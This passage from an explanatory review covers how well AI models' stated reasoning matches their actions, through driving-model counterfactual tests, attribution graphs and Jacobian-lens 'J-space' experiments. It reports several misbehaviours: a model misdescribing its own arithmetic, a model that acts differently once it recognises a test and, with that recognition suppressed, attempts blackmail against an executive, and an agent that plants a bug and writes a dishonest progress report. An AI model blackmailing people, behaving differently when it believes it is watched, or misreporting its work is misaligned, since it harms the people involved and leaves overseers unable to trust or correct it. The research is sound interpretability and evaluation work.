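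Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four models. In one, a language model rewrote the stated decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. In another, they replaced the decision with a standard sentence that negated it. They also deleted the text altogether. Since any change of wording might disturb the trajectory, they made a paraphrase with the same meaning as a control. They compared the effects with what happened when they blanked the cameras. If D is the average distance between two trajectories, the relative effect of an edit is

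[D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)] / D(cameras blanked, original).

The last column of the table comes from a separate check without any editing. It shows how often the side where the trajectory ended, left or right, matched the direction the model had written that it would go.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
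| AutoVLA | 19.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | 4.4% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's trajectory nearly always matched the direction given in its text, but changing the text had little effect on the trajectory. The two probably have a common cause, such as the road layout or the driving instruction the model receives. A passenger could use the text to predict which way the car will go, but agreement between a model's text and its actions doesn't show that its stated reasons influence those actions.

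Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its trajectories changed whenever the meaning of the text changed, but they went in the stated direction in only 46 percent of cases, about the rate expected by chance. The check may undercount matches. The model's stated manoeuvres include small nudges around obstacles, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left may still end up to the right of where it started. Curvature alone could produce many of these mismatches, so a better check would measure movement relative to the lane.

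The percentages also understate the effects, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote Alpamayo-1.5's decision, the end of its trajectory moved about 2.1 metres more than after a paraphrase, a large shift for a car avoiding a parked truck. A small response to a rewritten decision may be safe, since the cameras still show where the truck is. But a model that follows its cameras when they conflict with the text isn't relying on the text as its reason.

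Manalu and colleagues also edited the images, removing objects that three of the models had named in their reasoning. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing objects, so the text did depend on what the cameras showed. Some trajectories still didn't match the manoeuvre described in the new text, although they don't report a rate.

### Training a driving model to do what it writes

Foutter and colleagues considered the overwriting test impractical as a training signal, so they rewarded consistency instead. They trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to judge whether each part of a driving model's reasoning fitted the next and whether the trajectory fitted the reasoning. On held-out drives in Germany, trajectories fitted the written justification 43.2 percent of the time before reinforcement learning. This rose to 59.1 percent when training rewarded only accurate trajectories and to 71.1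 percent when it also rewarded consistency. The model trained for consistency was about 4 percent less accurate than the model trained only for accuracy.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results, so some of the improvement could come from learning what Gemini accepts. However, its judgments of whether trajectories fitted justifications agreed with the majority of human annotators in 83 of 94 cases. A more basic limit, which AutoVLA's results suggest and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can learn to write text that fits its trajectory while still computing the trajectory in some other way.

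Foutter and colleagues also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 driving scenes. The model trained for consistency produced a suitable trajectory in 31.8 percent of scenes but suitable reasoning in only 18.2 percent, so in some scenes it reacted to a hazard without giving it as a reason. It got both right, with the reasoning matching the action, in 7.6 percent of scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is only about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. A version trained only for accurate trajectories wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

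### Random draws and plans that are hard to carry out

Some mismatches come from the way experimenters select an action. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of agents that decided whether to dismiss security alerts or escalate them for review. For each decision, the experimenters' program calculated how likely the model was to choose each action, then used those probabilities to draw one at random, separately from the answer and reason the model wrote. If the model has a 60 percent chance of choosing dismissal and writes a reason for dismissing, the draw will contradict that reason 40 percent of the time.

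When agents could see one another's reasons, the action the program drew for an agent contradicted the agent's written reason in 27.2 percent of 92,874 decisions. When reasons were hidden, the figure was 3.3 percent. Magistrali and Shani discarded the contradictory reasons and often had the model write new ones to fit the drawn action, so the new reasons were post-hoc explanations. An experimenter who didn't know how the program drew its actions could easily mistake these contradictions for a knowing-doing gap.

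Random sampling doesn't explain most of the other results in this section. In the printed bandit example and in STOCKTAKE, the models ran at temperature 0, so they picked the most likely token each time. The Alpamayo models generate trajectories partly by chance, but if their words determined their direction apart from some noise, the median "left" trajectory would still end well to the left of the median "right" one. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two medians were 1 centimetre apart.

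A model may also depart from a correct plan because the plan is too hard to carry out. This can't explain why Gemma pressed green, since pressing an untried button is no harder than pressing green. It is a more plausible explanation for STOCKTAKE, where an agent that has diagnosed a congested port must still balance shipping, storage and lost sales over several weeks. Similarly, a driving model that writes "yield to the cyclist" must still turn that into exact positions and speeds. In such cases the model may be trying to follow its stated plan and doing it badly, rather than acting for some other reason.

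Experimenters could test why an agent's actions depart from its stated reasoning by giving it the correct action in words, such as "order 20 units by sea" or "slow to 10 kilometres an hour over the next three seconds". If the agent then performs well, it can carry out the action but has trouble choosing it from its diagnosis. If it still performs badly, it either can't carry out the action or isn't using the text. Repeating the test with other exact instructions would help tell these apart, because a clumsy agent's actions should still shift toward each instruction, while an agent that ignores the text should act the same way every time.

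## Evidence from inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, it describes adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the calculation through the network and found a different method. One path estimated the sum, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5.

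Together these determine the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the sum to the range 88 to 97, the sum must be 95. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced has no step that carries a one, even at a coarser level of description.

The model gets the right answer but gives a false account of how it got it. No one could have discovered this from the transcript alone, because the schoolbook method also gives 95. The model may have learned to describe carrying from text that explains addition, which need not have affected how it adds.

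### What an attribution graph shows

The individual units of a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute set of units, called *features*, to reproduce much of what the model's layers compute while keeping only a few features active at a time. Features are easier to label. For example, one might be active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the largest contributions in a diagram called an *attribution graph*. To check a graph, they suppressed features in the original model and tested whether its output changed as the graph implied.

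The substitute only approximates the original, so part of each computation stays unexplained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the network drew on at each step, without explaining why. Researchers then simplify the graph and group its features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues said they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published circuits are therefore selected from the successful cases, and the addition example doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

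The graph also shows how Haiku got 95, but not how it came to write about carrying or whether it had usable information about its two paths when it did. To find out, researchers need to know which of its internal states a network can report.

### A lens for what a model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to look for such states and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let h(ℓ, t) be the *activation* for the token at position t, meaning the list of numbers that represents it at layer ℓ. Let h(final, t′) be the activation after the last layer at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. A small change to h(ℓ, t) also changes h(final, t′), and the table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and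 over 1,000 passages of text:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)].

The model already has a fixed table, W, that turns a final activation into a score for every token it could write next. The *Jacobian lens* uses J(ℓ) to translate an activation from the middle of the network into the terms of the last layer, and then applies W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, either now or later.

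Averaging a pattern's effect across passages separates a general tendency from a local one. In an invented example, strengthening one pattern of activity by a unit raises the score for "Spanish" by 0.5 in a passage about schools and by 0.3 in a letter, so its average effect is 0.4. Strengthening another pattern by a unit raises the score by 0.8 in the passage about schools and lowers it by 0.8 in the letter. Its average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect it, even though it has the larger effect in both passages.

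For each token, the lens gives one direction in which an activation can change, called a J-lens vector. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so combining unlimited J-lens vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set closest to it. This part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. The lens gave meaningful words from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where it mostly gave the next token.

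### Whether these words drive what the model reports

In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When the researchers replaced the model's "Soccer" vector with an equally strong "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". The vector therefore affected the answer and was not just a record of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such a record to a scoreboard, which shows the state of a game without affecting it.

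This result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model writes. A more informative test is whether the model's other information about rugby could have changed the answer just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part and a remainder.

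The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the other part. The figure was 88 percent with pure J-lens vectors. When the researchers swapped the other part but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, its effect fell to zero, so its small influence on the report seems to have passed through the J-space.

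The researchers scaled every change to the same size before comparing them. The J-space part has 6.5 percent of the variance and so about a quarter of the length of the whole, which meant they had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part affects reports far more than the remainder does at equal size. It doesn't directly measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength, although the test that held the J-space values fixed makes a large separate contribution from the remainder unlikely.

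A J-lens vector seems to do more than push the model to write a word. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in it, and added the "lightning" vector while it was reading this message. The model wrote "lightning" only when it reached the point in its reply where it named the thought. These reports also depended on a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling the 1 percent of heads that best relayed J-space content cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling other heads did not reduce it.

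The same vectors also affect steps that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new step 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

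Swaps of an intermediate step, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer did, which suggests that the model used the step to find the answer. The alternative explanation is that the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8", so swapping it changed the answer directly. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, he reports that the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some of his prompts, which weakens the evidence for a separate step on those prompts.

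### Writing Spanish while calling it French

If the model reports from the J-space, some of its skills might not use the J-space at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named. For each passage, they gave the model four kinds of task:

- naming the language
- answering a question that depended on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
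- continuing the passage
- saying whether the passage switched to another language partway through.

The researchers then swapped the vector for the true language with the vector for another. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial, while its continuations and its detection of inserted sentences hardly changed.

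The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it. The swap shows that the presence of "Spanish" in the J-space is not why the model writes Spanish, though a researcher who only read the lens might have concluded that it was.

The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model's representations of the passage were intact. The model could use those representations to continue the passage. The same passage was available when it had to name the language, but it answered according to the edited value. The two tasks therefore relied on different sources, even though all the information came from one text. If someone had asked this altered model to continue the passage and then name the language it was writing in, it might well have produced good Spanish and a false report.

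### Counting characters without a reportable count

The other dissociation involves text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such text, a model must detect when a line is full, although its input is tokens, not letters. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages and varied what they asked the model to do with each. When it only had to continue the text, it broke lines at about the right point, but essentially no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

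When the researchers asked how long the lines in one passage were, the model answered "46". Number words now appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The researchers also asked for the first letter of the count. The model answered "F", for forty-six, and the swap changed this to "S", for the sixties. Numbers appeared at even more positions in that task, although the model never wrote a number.

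Exchanging the lens vectors for numbers did not move the line breaks, but this adds little to the finding that the lens contained no count, because exchanging vectors that are barely active does almost nothing. The contrast between tasks is stronger evidence. The passage was the same and the model handled it well each time, but the count was in a form the model could report only when the model was asked about it.

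The model places the line break without using the representation from which it answers questions, which resembles automatic skill in people. It can still report the count, because a question was enough to bring the count into the J-space. The absence of a count in the lens during ordinary writing therefore doesn't show that the model can't state one.

The experiment doesn't show whether both tasks use the same count. The model might keep one estimate for breaking lines and work out another when asked. If researchers changed the estimate that governs line breaks and the reported number changed with it, that would suggest a single count. The model was also reporting a fact about the text, not its method. It could correctly answer "46" and still misdescribe how it counts characters, just as Haiku gave the correct sum, 95, but misdescribed how it added.

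Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who study consciousness, suggested a related experiment to the Anthropic team and describe it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). It used the logic of Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion instructions. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early layers of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different one. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. In this task, the model needed the early representation to withhold an answer that it could produce without it.

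### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They spared any word among the ten that the unaltered model was most likely to write next, to avoid simply deleting its answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, and judging sentiment and grammaticality. It did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, writing sonnets, and reasoning over several steps, scoring well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. The heaviest version of the treatment cut its accuracy on the multi-step questions to nearly zero.

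On mathematics problems, suppressing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes down the intermediate steps, it does not have to hold them internally.

They describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the lost ones as flexible, but another difference between the two groups could explain part of the pattern. In all five tasks that survived, the model chooses from a few options or copies from the prompt, while in the seven that suffered, it has to produce its own words. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that promote words, so removing them may make it harder to find a word that isn't in the prompt, whether or not the task needs reasoning. This would explain why trivia suffered and multiple-choice questions did not, though both draw on stored facts. It would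 not explain the swap experiments, in which changing an unwritten "spider" to "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave.

Suppressing part of the J-space also affected what models wrote about themselves. When asked to describe its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently but in a flatter, more mechanical style. The same happened when it described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the change in style isn't evidence that the original descriptions accurately reported an inner state.

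### Information the model has but doesn't report

A lens for reportable content can show what a model leaves out of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected, as if it had chosen that one. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases. However, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after the false choice, much more strongly than when they had filled in its real preference.

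This resembles the experiments in which people defend a photograph they did not choose. Experimenters can't easily tell whether a person who gives a fluent defence has some trace of the mismatch. Here the network appeared to register a conflict that was absent from its text. The model argued for factual errors, or for choices that clearly didn't suit the person in question, in only 3 percent of cases, so it wasn't willing to defend just anything. However, the researchers did not test what changed when the "BUT" signal was removed, so it may have played no part in the defence that followed.

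The researchers did remove the signal in another case. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The test was whether it would resort to blackmail. It never did in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, it mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

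In this case the model's frequent comment that it was being tested identified a real influence on its behaviour. This was not the whole explanation, because the altered model still declined in 93 percent of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The unaltered runs alone could not have shown how much each consideration mattered.

If models reason with the same representations that they report from, training a model's reports might change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations relevant to the task. They did not train its behaviour on the tasks. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress summary in cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. Its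 average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens. Removing 176 vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22, close to its level before training, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23. The removal also made the untrained model worse on that test, so undoing the training may not account for all of the rise. Still, the first result is good evidence that the explanations a model could give and its actions can share a cause inside the network.

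### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model through text it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a researcher has to guess that the words belong together. The lens also doesn't show how words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear in a list with no sign of which led to which. This matters for reports of methods, because a step in a method may not fit in a token. One of Haiku's two paths in the addition represented something like "the sum ends in 5", which no single token expresses. The model might still be able to describe that in a sentence even if the lens failed to find it.

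Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap, such as France for China, could redirect questions about capitals, languages and continents alike. Across countries, months, animals and number words, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked well for countries and poorly for number words. They say the model might calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or might represent them in the J-space in a way that the lens vectors don't match. Only the first explanation would limit what the model can report about its arithmetic, since the second concerns only what researchers can find.

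In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long discuss this problem by distinguishing the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the set of representations the model really uses for reasoning and report. The W-space might have a single representation for a sheepdog, or different ones for a dog that chases and a dog that is chased. They think the J-space may only partly overlap with the W-space. Nanda likewise expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that don't matter. He adds that such errors are probably worse when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because removing a lens vector may remove only part of the concept and also disturb other things.

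These errors don't affect all the results equally. When a swap changes the model's answer in just the expected way, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and from pesetas to francs, random disturbance of the network is an unlikely explanation. A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may write Spanish without using any reportable representation of the language, or it may use one that the "Spanish" vector doesn't fully capture. The second explanation is less likely because the same edit reliably changed the answers to other questions, but it remains possible.

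Gurnee and colleagues also propose treating independence from the J-space as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, the finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. The language and line-break experiments avoid this problem because the researchers picked tasks, such as continuing a text fluently, that seem automatic on other grounds. But they admit they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. To test the claim properly, someone who doesn't know the results could sort a large set of tasks into automatic and flexible, and the researchers could then check how well the sorting predicts the effects of suppressing the J-space.

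The outside commentators disagree about how much structure the experiments have revealed. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The lens selects representations by their influence on later words, so it is bound to find influential ones, and a collection of separate mechanisms could therefore look unified. They also point out that nobody has yet shown how information gets into the J-space, and predicting what a model can report would require knowing this.

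Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, are more enthusiastic. The theory holds that people become conscious of information when a *global workspace* in the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a close functional analogue of this workspace, though they note differences, such as its lack of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. More relevant here, they suspect that language models, like people, can report on some of their processing but invent accounts of the rest. They cite the addition example as a sign of this but say the evidence isn't yet sufficient.

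### Testing where an explanation comes from

Internal evidence can show whether a model used information about the cause of its answer when it wrote its explanation, which a transcript can't show. This takes more than one experiment. Researchers first have to change the supposed cause and show that the answer changes. They then have to find information about that cause in the network while the model writes its explanation. Finally, they have to change that information during the explanation, with the original answer already fixed, and see whether the explanation changes. They should also test an unrelated change of the same size as a control.

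For the addition, Lindsey and colleagues did the first part. Their graph shows that Haiku's explanation is false, but not whether any information about the two paths was available to Haiku when it wrote about carrying. For the false choices between animal welfare and food prices, Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of conflict at the right moment but did not change it. Their sport experiment did change a report by changing the state behind it, but the model only had to name a sport, not explain why it had chosen that one. None of these experiments traces a path from the method a model used to the words it wrote to explain that method.

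Better translations of a network's activity would make such experiments easier. A *natural-language autoencoder* turns an activation into a written description and tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Its descriptions can contain whole phrases and relations, which the Jacobian lens cannot provide. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions take more computation to produce and may include details with no basis in the activation.

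Even if an autoencoder can rebuild an activation from a description, the description could misstate what the activation does. It only needs to contain enough clues to identify the activation. Suppose a description of Haiku's activity read "adding the tens after carrying one", and the autoencoder had learned to rebuild the right activation from those words. The description would pass the reconstruction test used in training, yet repeat Haiku's mistake about its own method. To catch this, researchers would have to change the part of the activation that supposedly represents the carried one and check whether the tens digit changes.
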